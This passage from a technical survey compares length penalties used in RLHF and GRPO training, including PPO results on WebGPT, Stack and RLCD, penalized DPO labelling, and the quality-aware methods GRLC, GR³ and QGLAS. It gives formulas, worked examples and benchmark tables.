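$$\mathrm{Cov}(R-\alpha\,\mathrm{len},\ \mathrm{len})=\mathrm{Cov}(R,\mathrm{len})-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{len})$$

The push disappears at $\alpha^*=\mathrm{Cov}(R,\mathrm{len})/\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{len})$, the slope of a straight line fitted to reward against length. For the four answers in the earlier GRPO example, this slope is 0.0044 points per token.

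| Length | Reward | Charge at 0.0044 per token | Reward after charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 0.66 | −0.56 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| 250 | 0.8 | 1.10 | −0.30 |

With the penalty, the group no longer pushes the policy towards longer or shorter answers. But the 100-token answer now ranks first, although the reward model scored it at 0.2 and the 250-token answer at 0.8. The penalty is the same whatever caused that 0.6-point gap. The new order is an improvement if the gap came from length bias, but if only the long answer solved the user's problem, training now favours an answer that doesn't.

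*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of the formula with $\sigma$. The standard deviation of the rewards isn't enough to set the penalty coefficient, because the covariance between reward and length also matters and can keep changing as the policy's answers change. The coefficient $\sigma/N$ equals $\alpha^*$ only when $N$ equals the standard deviation of length divided by the correlation between reward and length. If the correlation is 0.72 and the standard deviation of length is 72 tokens, $N$ has to be 100. A coefficient that is right at the start of training can be too low or too high a few hundred steps later. Instead of deriving $\alpha$, Chen and colleagues treated it as a constant and tuned it by trial.

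### Results with PPO on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B with their penalty on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Only the RLCD run succeeded. The reward did not rise during training on the other two datasets, and they left those runs out of their results. They also tried raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 and rescaling the rewards, neither of which uses answer length. Each cell below gives the mean answer length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

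| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Higher KL coefficient | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |

On RLCD, the penalty prevented nearly two thirds of the growth in length. The penalized model kept most of the gain in learned reward, scoring 5.20, compared with 4.4 for the SFT model and 5.50 for ordinary PPO. However, judges preferred it to ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. That result places it about halfway between the SFT model and ordinary PPO, and the difference from 50% is statistically significant. These win rates are not corrected for length, so part of the loss may reflect the judges' preference for longer text.

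The researchers take the failures on WebGPT and Stack as further evidence that PPO relies on length to raise the reward. This is plausible for WebGPT, where hardly any of the reward gain remained at fixed length. If a reward model has learned mostly to favor length, penalizing length leaves the policy little else to improve. The explanation is weaker for Stack, where about half the gain remained at fixed length and the penalty per token was the mildest of the three. Instability may have contributed. The runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps, and the researchers say stable convergence depended heavily on the KL coefficient and the batch size. They also tried a penalty that applied only beyond a threshold, which failed in similar ways, and they report that stricter versions generally made convergence harder.

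A higher KL coefficient can shorten answers, but the KL term penalizes departures from the SFT model, regardless of the answer's length, so it isn't a length penalty. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, a higher coefficient cut the mean length on WebGPT from 230 to 120 tokens. On RLCD, it made answers slightly longer than ordinary PPO did, and the judges still preferred ordinary PPO. The researchers could not raise the coefficient further without impeding convergence.

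Reward scaling replaces each score with $(R-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are moving averages of the batch mean and standard deviation. This leaves the ranking of any two answers unchanged, so it cannot make a short answer outscore a long one that was ahead before. It does change the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty. Apart from a constant, maximizing $(R-\mu)/\sigma-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the same as maximizing $R-\lambda\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}$, so rescaling multiplies the KL coefficient by $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 3, a coefficient of 0.04 behaves like one of 0.12. If $\sigma$ is below 1, rescaling weakens the KL penalty. The size of the reward can also affect how a short PPO run learns, so reward scaling and changing the KL coefficient directly need not give identical results. On WebGPT and Stack, the two methods produced answers of similar length.

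Reward scaling on WebGPT is the most encouraging result in the table. It removed more than three quarters of the growth in length, and its 49% win rate did not differ significantly from that of ordinary PPO. On Stack and RLCD, the judges preferred ordinary PPO by a significant margin. In every successful run, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the learned reward was lower than under ordinary PPO. The share of the reward gain that came from length stayed much the same, so the policies had mostly made smaller gains in the same way as under ordinary PPO.

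### A sweep of penalties and reward clipping

Chen and colleagues compared methods across many runs, because the result of a single run depends on its settings as well as the method and can mislead. Their starting model was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and they trained their reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The reward model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.45. It matched people's choices on 86.8% of test pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but on only 39.3% of pairs where they had chosen the shorter one, which is worse than guessing.

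GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers summarized the verdicts as a win score:

$$\text{win score}=50+100\times\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{n}$$

With 120 wins, 90 ties and 90 losses, the win score is 60. Because GPT-4 may itself rate longer responses higher, Chen and colleagues plotted win score against mean response length for the models from all their runs. For each method, they then traced the best score reached at each length, a curve called a Pareto front. A method counts as better if its curve is higher at the same length.

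For PPO, *ODIN* lists 324 combinations of settings, from three learning rates, three limits on the size of each update, four KL coefficients, three batch sizes for sampled answers and three settings for reward clipping. The researchers did not finish every run at the lowest KL coefficient. They gave length penalties a smaller search, with four values for PPO, from 0.00005 to 0.001 points per token. They also tried six values, from 0.000001 to 0.001, with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that uses the reward of the policy's most likely answer as its baseline instead of a value function. An extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.1 points at the highest penalty and by 0.0001, which is practically nothing, at the lowest.

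The length penalty raised the best scores at a given length for both PPO and ReMax, but it helped less than the researchers' own proposal, a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. The improvement over unpenalized training may be somewhat overstated, because testing several penalty strengths gave penalized training more points on the plot, and extra points can raise a Pareto front but never lower it. The comparison also covers a narrow range of lengths, about 185 to 220 tokens for PPO and 210 to 260 for ReMax (Vicuna's own answers averaged 220), so it provides little evidence about runs in which answers double in length.

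Reward clipping instead replaces any score above a limit $c$ with $c$, and any score below $-c$ with $-c$. With $c=2$, answers that score 2.5 and 4 earn the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by adding text to move from one to the other. But clipping applies to high scores whatever their cause, so a short, excellent answer loses its advantage too. For PPO, a well-chosen limit improved scores at lengths close to Vicuna's. For ReMax, a limit of 1 was low enough to hinder learning.

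The settings also affected one another. Without reward clipping, a higher KL coefficient prevented large increases in length but lowered the win score. With clipping, the coefficient made little difference. Allowing only small updates gained about 2.5 points without clipping, but with clipping both the smallest and the largest update limits beat the middle one. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing these settings together. Each PPO run took about 11 hours on eight A100 processors, so testing even four penalty strengths takes nearly two days on that hardware.

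*ODIN* also reports a human evaluation in which eight college students rated 90 samples each, comparing answers from models trained with the two-output reward model to answers from models trained with a length penalty. Each comparison used 60 prompts, and every sample received at least three ratings. To keep length from deciding the result, Chen and colleagues matched the models' mean lengths at 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax and at 230 and 240 for PPO. The students preferred the two-output models in all five comparisons, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. The rating guidelines listed brevity among the qualities to value.

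This is evidence that a better reward model beats a length penalty, but the students never compared penalized models with unpenalized ones, so it is still unclear whether the penalty made answers more helpful to people. A penalty can also fail to remove unnecessary text. In one published example, the penalized PPO model correctly refuses to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, but takes 69 tokens because it adds a reminder that this is basic maths and an offer of further help. The model trained with the two-output reward needs 18 tokens.

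### Charging for length when labelling pairs

A length penalty can also be used without PPO or GRPO. In online preference learning, a model repeatedly generates answers, a reward model labels some of them as chosen or rejected, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the resulting pairs. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward before labelling changes the pairs but not the DPO loss function.

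*RLHF Workflow* (2024) used a length penalty with Llama-3-8B. For each prompt, the reward model ranked eight sampled answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Training ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The penalized version subtracted 0.001 per character from each answer's reward before ranking.

A length penalty applied when building DPO pairs affects training only if it changes which answers enter the pair or which of them is chosen. Suppose one answer has 1,800 characters and a score of 3.0, and another has 1,000 characters and a score of 2.4. A penalty of 0.001 per character lowers their scores to 1.2 and 1.4, so the shorter answer becomes the chosen one. If the longer answer had scored 3.5, it would have stayed ahead at 1.7, and DPO would have trained on the same pair as without the penalty.

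In this experiment, the mean response length on Arena-Hard fell by 42%, from 656 to 382, presumably in tokens. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, while the Arena-Hard score, which had no length correction, fell from 29.1 to 22.1. Language models judged the responses on both benchmarks. Accuracy on school maths fell from 80.7% to 78.8%, and accuracy on one set of programming problems rose from 64.6% to 66.5%.

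*RLHF Workflow* suggests that Arena-Hard may need its own length correction. A third model in the same experiment, trained with a reward model that had a stronger length bias, supports this. Its answers averaged 745 in length, and it scored higher than the penalized model on Arena-Hard (24.3 to 22.1) but much lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval (20.7% to 38.1%). Still, the penalized model may have lost some useful detail on Arena-Hard's demanding prompts. Without human judgements, it is hard to say how much of the seven-point drop came from missing detail and how much from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

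In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) later applied the same penalty to a version of Mistral-7B and found almost no effect. They first tried three penalty strengths for one round of training, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Price per character | Mean length in characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,418 | 10.48% |
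| 0.0001 | 1,414 | 10.72% |
| 0.001 | 1,406 | 9.60% |
| 0.01 | 1,433 | 11.02% |

The largest penalty produced the longest answers. Kim and colleagues continued with a penalty of 0.001, which had shortened answers the most. After four rounds, answers averaged 1,689 characters, compared with 1,709 without the penalty, and the length-controlled win rate was 12.19% instead of 13.13%. A length term inside the DPO loss did slightly better, with an average of 1,613 characters and a win rate of 13.07%. Kim and colleagues conclude that such heuristic methods are often unstable.

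The lower win rate may be noise. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training of two other methods with different random seeds, one method's win rate varied by about 1 percentage point and the other's by about 1.7. The lack of any effect on length is harder to explain. At 0.01 reward points per character, an answer 200 characters longer than the other loses 2 more points, which should reverse many preference labels unless the reward model's scores were very far apart. Unlike *RLHF Workflow*, Kim and colleagues sampled only two answers per prompt, so the penalty could reverse a pair but could not pick a shorter answer from a larger set. They also used a different reward model and far fewer prompts, 5,000 per round. Their main interest was a competing method, and they tuned the penalty only on the first round.

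### One price for every prompt

A fixed penalty per token treats all extra text alike, but prompts differ in how much text they need. Suppose the penalty is again 0.0027 per token and a user asks for the capital of Australia. The reward model scores an answer with 30 tokens of unnecessary history 0.15 points above the bare name. The penalty for the history is only about 0.08, so the padded answer still gets the higher reward. Another user asks how to replace an inner tube, and the complete instructions are 150 tokens longer than a version with steps missing. If the reward model scores the complete version 0.3 points higher, the penalty of about 0.4 for the extra tokens gives it the lower reward.

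The penalty per token would have to be above 0.005 to remove the history and below 0.002 to keep the repair instructions, so no single value does both. Adding a length threshold doesn't solve this either, because a threshold low enough to catch the padding about Australia would also penalize nearly every token of the instructions.

The penalty is also suited only to a reward that rises linearly with length. Chen and colleagues point out that a linear penalty can remove only linear correlation. For example, a reward model might add 0.4 points as an answer grows from 100 to 200 tokens and nothing after that. With a penalty of 0.002 points per token, padding an answer from 100 to 200 tokens still gains a net 0.2 points, so the penalty is too weak for short answers. Lengthening an answer from 200 to 400 tokens loses 0.4 points even though the reward model has no length bias in that range, so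 the penalty is too strong for long answers.

Someone who accepts all this can still prefer a simple penalty, because it needs no new preference data or reward model and takes one line of code. *RLHF Workflow* gives the ease of subtracting a length penalty as one reason for ranking answers with a scalar reward model instead of one that compares them in pairs. The penalty per token is also explicit, so a developer can calculate how much extra reward an answer needs to offset 150 more tokens. This is much harder to work out for a reward model trained on rebalanced data. If answers come out too short, the developer can lower the penalty and train the policy again. Singhal and colleagues, despite their failed runs, regard their interventions as legitimate ways for practitioners to control length.

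This defence is strongest when the prompts call for answers of similar length, as in summarizing posts from one forum. For a general assistant, an adjustable penalty is less of an advantage, because the penalty that suits one kind of prompt harms answers to another, and each adjustment requires a training run.

Developers still use simple penalties. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, includes one in its final RLHF stage, partly because the model's answers had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. The penalty is linear and applies only to over-length answers whose raw reward is positive. The second condition is somewhat arbitrary because the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine where zero lies. In the recipe's data, the same reward model gives chosen answers an average reward of 17.06 on one preference dataset and −4.23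 on another.

On the newer version of Arena-Hard, the final stage raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. *Rufus-Air* reports no run of this stage without the length penalty, so the gains show that training can succeed with the penalty, but not that the penalty helped. The earlier reasoning stage uses a penalty that adapts to the problem by comparing each answer's length with that of the shortest correct answer in its group.

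## Penalties that take account of quality

Under a fixed penalty per token, the policy can raise its reward just by writing less, even if the shorter answer is useless. Suppose the reward model scores a vague 100-token answer at 0.2 and a useful 300-token answer at 0.6. With a penalty of 0.0025 per token, the vague answer's reward is −0.05 and the useful answer's is −0.15, so training reinforces the vague one.

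Three designs from 2025 and 2026 tie the length term to quality and work with the graded scores that reward models produce. Group Relative Length Control (GRLC) gives an extra bonus to short answers that score well, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³) multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it, and Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS) adjusts the advantage rather than the reward.

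### Why brevity can pay for a poor answer

Li and colleagues, who proposed GR³, write additive penalties in the general form $\hat R=R+\lambda S$, where $S$ is higher for shorter answers and $\lambda$ sets its weight. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves

$$\hat R-\mathbb{E}[\hat R]=(R-\mu_R)+\lambda(S-\mu_S)$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group means of $R$ and $S$. The length term has the same weight however good or bad the answers are. If all eight answers in a group are equally useless, $R-\mu_R$ is zero for each of them and only length is left. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales even a small length difference up to a full-sized advantage. The policy learns to give a shorter useless answer.

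In their RLHF experiments, Li and colleagues found that additive penalties shortened answers quickly and lowered the task reward at every value of $\lambda$ they tried. When they used the additive penalty from the model Kimi k1.5 on maths problems, training collapsed.

When a program can check answers, developers can limit the damage by linking the penalty to correctness. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small open model, gives one such formula for reasoning tasks:

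$$r=r^{\text{base}}-\alpha\,p\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{L-b}{L_{\max}-b},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $L$ is the answer's length, $b$ is the median length of earlier correct answers to the same problem, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $p$ is the share of the current group that is correct. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and half the group correct, an answer can lose at most 0.25 points, so a correct answer scores at least 0.75 and a wrong one scores at most 0. The penalty nearly disappears on problems that the policy almost never solves.

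A reward model's scores have no built-in cutoff between right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues tried setting one by penalizing length only in answers that scored above a chosen threshold. Every threshold they tested gave a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and made answers shorter than the starting model's.

### Length adjustments within a group

NVIDIA introduced GRLC in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model that writes hidden reasoning before its answer. For RLHF, the model generated 16 responses to each prompt. A reward model compared each response with the next, and the last with the first, scoring both responses in each pair for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Each response's base reward was the average of its two scores. This method takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

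Responses grew rapidly under this reward, but mostly in the hidden reasoning, which the reward model did not receive. Length bias in the reward model therefore can't directly explain most of the growth. NVIDIA explains it as the model being trained using more computation to get better scores, on prompts that mostly don't need extensive reasoning.

GRLC measures the reasoning and the final answer separately. For each part, it places every response on a scale from 1 (the shortest in the group) to 0 (the longest), then subtracts the group's mean:

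$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},\qquad \tilde w_i=w_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j$$

$$R_i=B_i+\lambda_{\mathrm t}\,\tilde w_{i,\mathrm t}+\lambda_{\mathrm a}\,\tilde w_{i,\mathrm a}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of that part of response $i$, $N$ is the number of responses in the group, and $B_i$ is the base reward. The subscript t marks the reasoning, or thinking, and a marks the final answer. The adjustments add up to zero, so they leave the group's average reward unchanged. GRLC then adds a bonus for the response $k$ with the shortest reasoning, and another for the response $m$ with the shortest answer, provided that its base reward reaches the group's 80th percentile, $\tau$:

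$$R_k\leftarrow R_k+\beta_{\mathrm t}\,\mathbf 1[B_k\ge\tau],\qquad R_m\leftarrow R_m+\beta_{\mathrm a}\,\mathbf 1[B_m\ge\tau]$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA set all four coefficients to 0.5.

For example, four final answers of 200, 300, 400 and 600 tokens have scale values of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5625. Their adjustments are about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28 points. If the 200-token answer also scores in the top fifth, it receives the bonus for a short answer and gains 0.72 points in total. Otherwise, no answer in the group receives the bonus.

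Only the bonus depends on quality. A short, poor response still gets the +0.22, so GRLC keeps part of the weakness of an additive penalty. The length terms can also be large. A high-scoring response that is shortest in both parts gains 2 points over one that is longest in both, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Dividing by the range also causes a problem when lengths are nearly equal. If the answers in a group have 300 or 301 tokens, the one-token difference changes the score by the full 0.5 points. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in a penalty that depends on the standard deviation of length, which shrinks when the policy gives similar answers to an easy problem. In their runs, that penalty lowered accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 from 87.2% with ordinary GRPO to 76.0% at one strength and 60.5% at another.

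NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without loss of accuracy. This figure measures a change within one training run, so it doesn't isolate the effect of GRLC from that of the rest of the training.

NVIDIA was still using group-relative penalties on reasoning and answer length a year later. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a report on a small conversational model, describes raising these penalties after both the reasoning and the answers had grown considerably longer. It reports that alternately tightening and loosening the length controls then improved accuracy while keeping verbosity lower, but gives no figures for this comparison. Nanbeige4.2-3B's training also alternated between phases with and without its length penalty, to preserve exploration.

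### Multiplying instead of subtracting

GR³ divides the reward by an amount that grows with length:

$$\hat R_i=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the mean length of the answers in the group. An answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 whatever its length, so shortening a worthless answer gains nothing. With $\alpha=0.33$ and a mean length of 200 tokens, the vague answer from the earlier example drops from 0.2 to 0.17 and the useful one from 0.6 to 0.40. A larger $\alpha$ would not reverse their order, because the ranking approaches one by reward per token as $\alpha$ increases, and these two answers tie on that measure.

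Writing $S$ for the factor that multiplies the reward, Li and colleagues show what remains after subtracting the group's mean:

$$RS-\mathbb{E}[RS]=R(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S(R-\mu_R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)$$

The reward $R$ now multiplies the length difference $S-\mu_S$, so length matters little for poor answers and more for good ones. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the length penalty applies only to correct answers.

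Multiplying the reward by a length penalty works only if the reward is never negative. If an answer has a raw score of −2 and $\alpha$ is 0.33, its penalized score is −1.50 at average length and −1.20 at twice that length, so GR³ would reward padding. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of a reference answer and applying the logistic function, which gives a reward between 0 and 1.

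Dividing by the group's mean length also helps because a fixed penalty per token doesn't suit every prompt. An extra 150 tokens matter much more when answers average 30 tokens than when they average 600. But because the penalty is relative, doubling the length of every answer in the group wouldn't change any of the rewards. Like GRLC, GR³ therefore sets no target length and relies on the policy sometimes producing a shorter answer that is also good.

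To choose $\alpha$, Li and colleagues run a short trial and measure how often the following condition holds:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha}\ \ge\ \mu_{\hat R}$$

The left side is the reward for a hypothetical answer with the group's highest score and average length, and the right side is the group's mean reward after rescaling. $\alpha$ is set to the largest value that satisfies the condition in at least 99.9% of groups. This usually keeps a top-scoring answer of average length from falling below the group's mean reward, but longer ones still can. If nearly all the answers share the top score, the group's mean reward is close to the mean for those answers, so the longest of them must fall below it however small $\alpha$ is.

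Li and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.33 for maths and code but only 0.00133 for chat. At the chat setting, doubling an answer from the mean length lowers its reward by about 0.13%. Such a small penalty can work probably because of the logistic function combined with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Once the policy's answers beat the reference by 6 to 8 points, their rewards all lie between 0.9975 and 0.9997, so a difference of 0.0013 matters. The same difference has little effect early in training, when rewards still differ by tenths of a point. This would also explain why answers in the chat runs first grew longer and then shrank.

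GR³ raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto from 77.2 to 92.8, while its mean response length rose only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. The table compares GR³ with ordinary GRPO on the same reward model. Each cell gives the score and mean length in tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2, 1,171 | 90.6, 2,343 | 92.8, 1,178 |
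| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6, 1,139 | 85.8, 2,374 | 85.9, 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2, 778 | 53.5, 1,670 | 55.8, 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1, 737 | 33.9, 1,993 | 44.1, 859 |

Language models judged both benchmarks. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores include no correction for length, so a judge that was biased towards longer text would have favoured ordinary GRPO. Answers about half as long did at least as well, which is more impressive given this possible bias. Li and colleagues also turned off the models' hidden reasoning, so these token counts cover text a user would read.

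The GR³ paper suggests that GR³ can beat ordinary GRPO because long answers spread the training signal over many unimportant tokens. It supports this with a pair of sample solutions to a maths problem, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

### How a penalty flips an advantage

GRLC and GR³ both change the reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. This can turn a positive advantage negative, so that training suppresses an answer it would otherwise have reinforced. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, derive the effect by adding a length adjustment $\delta_i$ to each reward $r_i$:

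$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}\quad\longrightarrow\quad A_i'=\frac{(r_i-\bar r)+(\delta_i-\bar\delta)}{\sigma_{r+\delta}}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar\delta$ are group means. The standard deviation is positive, so the advantage's sign depends only on the numerator. A positive advantage becomes negative when $r_i-\bar r$ is smaller than $\bar\delta-\delta_i$. This can happen even to an answer with no adjustment, because adjustments to the other answers change the mean.

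Suppose answers A, B, C and D have rewards of 0.60, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.48. C and D are short, so each receives a bonus of 0.06, which raises the group's mean reward from 0.54 to 0.57.

| Answer | Reward | Minus the mean | Bonus | New reward | Minus the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.06 | 0 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| B | 0.56 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.52 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.58 | +0.01 |
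| D | 0.48 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.54 | −0.03 |

Training would have reinforced B and suppressed C. It now does the opposite, although B's own reward has not changed.

If A and B were correct and C and D wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0, the same bonus would only reduce their distances from the mean from 0.50 to 0.47. But larger penalties can flip the sign of an answer's advantage even with right-or-wrong rewards. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers. The longest correct answer, at 4,000 tokens, keeps a reward of only 0.2 after the length penalty, and its advantage falls from +1 to −0.17. *DRPO* therefore compares correct answers only with each other, so that a long one receives a weaker positive signal but never a negative one. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this cut length by 77% on school maths and lowered performance by 1.1%,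 while the next best method cut length by 68% and lowered performance by 4.3%.

A flip can happen even when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Suppose Nanbeige4.2-3B's formula, with an $\alpha$ of 0.5, is applied to a group of 16 answers, 15 of them correct. One correct answer runs to the maximum length, and the other 15 answers stay within the budget. The long correct answer gets a reward of 0.53, and the wrong answer gets 0. But the group's mean is 0.91, so training suppresses the long correct answer.

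A length penalty can also be limited to answers that already score poorly. In one training run in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), responses longer than 32,768 tokens lost up to 0.25 points, but only if their reward was at or below the group's mean. This can only lower the mean, so it can't turn an above-average answer's advantage negative. But a poor answer short enough to avoid the penalty can move from just below the mean to just above it.

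As with any length penalty, the new order does harm only if the reward model preferred B to C for its content rather than its length. Weng and colleagues treat a faulty reward as a separate problem and assume that the reward is a useful guide to quality, which is a substantial assumption for RLHF. They mainly used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which also doubled the length of answers in Li and colleagues' runs with ordinary GRPO.

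To see how common flips are, Weng and colleagues applied GR³ with $\alpha=0.3$ to stored groups of answers, using both the original graded rewards and four different conversions of those rewards to 0 or 1.

| Source of the reward | Signs flipped, graded rewards | Signs flipped, binary rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Model judge with a checklist | 18.56% | 0.15% |
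| Model judge giving one overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

For RLHF with a learned reward model, the relevant figure is about one answer in 20, less than half the average. The binary figures probably understate the problem in training on right-or-wrong tasks, because three of the four conversions marked a fixed quarter, half or three quarters of each group as correct. Those three never produced a group with 15 correct answers out of 16, where a small penalty can flip a sign.

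Weng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GR³ but changed the advantage whenever GR³ flipped its sign. They measured how much of the improvement from training without length control each version kept. Unmodified GR³ kept 75.5%. Setting flipped advantages to zero kept 86.8%, reversing their sign kept 83.6%, and restoring the original advantage kept 80.0%, all while shortening responses by about the same amount. Flips therefore seem to cause some of the quality loss. The ranking of the three corrections is less certain, because these percentages usually vary by about 4 points between training runs.

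### A bonus only for good answers

QGLAS avoids sign flips by calculating the advantage from quality alone and adding a length bonus afterwards:

$$\widetilde A_i=A_i+\lambda_g h_i,\qquad h_i=\begin{cases}\min(1,\ d_i/c) & \text{if } A_i>0 \text{ and } d_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad d_i=1-\frac{L_i}{L_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $L_i$ is the response's length, $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean length of the responses with a positive advantage, and $d_i$ is the fraction by which the response is shorter than that mean. This formula and the next omit a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $c=0.5$, the bonus reaches its maximum when a response is half the reference length. Responses with a negative advantage get no bonus for being short, and those with a positive advantage lose nothing for being long, so no advantage can change sign.

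The strength $\lambda_g$ depends on how far apart the rewards are:

$$\lambda_g=\frac{s_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_r}\,\beta_g,\qquad \beta_g=\beta_{\max}-(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{all}}$ is the highest reward in the group minus the 25th percentile, and $s_+$ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards among responses with a positive advantage. $\beta_g$ is close to its maximum when the good responses have nearly equal scores, which gives length more influence. It falls when one of them is clearly better, so that quality counts for more. Weng and colleagues set $\beta_{\min}$ to 0.3 and $\beta_{\max}$ to 0.6. They did not divide advantages by the standard deviation in their experiments, so they also left $\sigma_r$ out of the formula for $\lambda_g$.

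Suppose answers A and B from the earlier group have 400 and 300 tokens, and C and D have 150 each. Only A and B have positive advantages, so the reference length is 350. B is 14% shorter than that, which gives $h_B=0.29$. The 25th percentile of the rewards is 0.51, so $s_{\text{all}}=0.09$. With $s_+=0.04$, $\beta_g$ is 0.47 and $\lambda_g$ is 0.042. B gains 0.012, raising its advantage from 0.020 to 0.032. A's advantage stays at 0.06, and the advantages of C and D stay negative even though they are the shortest answers.

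QGLAS can still place a shorter good response above a slightly better one. With the learned reward model, it reversed the order of 3.5% of pairs in which both responses had positive advantages. The rate was 12.3% among the fifth of pairs with the closest scores and zero among the fifth with the widest gaps.

### The three methods at equal compression

Weng and colleagues compared the three methods on Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, training on about 13,000 open-ended prompts with a variant of GRPO. They tested instruction-following with IFBench. They also used the hard prompts and creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard-v2, with GPT-4.1 judging the responses. For each method, they tried several strengths and chose settings that shortened responses by about 30% compared with training on quality alone.

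| Model and training | Average score | Mean tokens | Quality gain kept | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 20.46 | 3,792 | | |
| Quality reward only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 100% | |
| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 75.5% | 32.9% |
| GRLC | 29.14 | 2,877 | 74.9% | 31.6% |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 102.0% | 32.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 42.95 | 6,571 | | |
| Quality reward only | 60.30 | 7,199 | 100% | |
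| GR³ | 55.14 | 4,780 | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| GRLC | 54.80 | 4,935 | 68.3% | 31.5% |
| QGLAS | 60.03 | 4,904 | 98.4% | 31.9% |

QGLAS kept 98.4% to 102.0% of the quality gain, compared with 68.3% to 75.5% for GR³ and GRLC. For Qwen3-4B, these percentages mostly reflect creative writing, because training on quality alone raised the creative writing score by 31.7 points and the hard-prompt score by only 5.4, and lowered the IFBench score by 2.3. On hard prompts, QGLAS and GRLC scored almost the same, 20.4 and 20.1, while GR³ scored 17.1.

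The token counts include hidden reasoning as well as the final answer, so they don't show how much less a user would have to read. Training on quality alone lengthened Qwen3-4B's responses by only 11%, while all three methods left them about a quarter shorter than before training. Much of what the methods removed may have been reasoning rather than padding in the answers.

Several checks support QGLAS's lead over GR³ and GRLC. Weng and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-4B training with three random seeds, and QGLAS had the highest average score of the three methods each time. A second judge, Qwen3.5-397B, ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4.1 on both sets of Arena-Hard prompts. In direct comparisons, where 50 is a tie, QGLAS scored 58.7 against GR³ and 55.1 against GRLC on hard prompts. On creative writing, it scored 65.9 against GR³ and 70.1 against GRLC.

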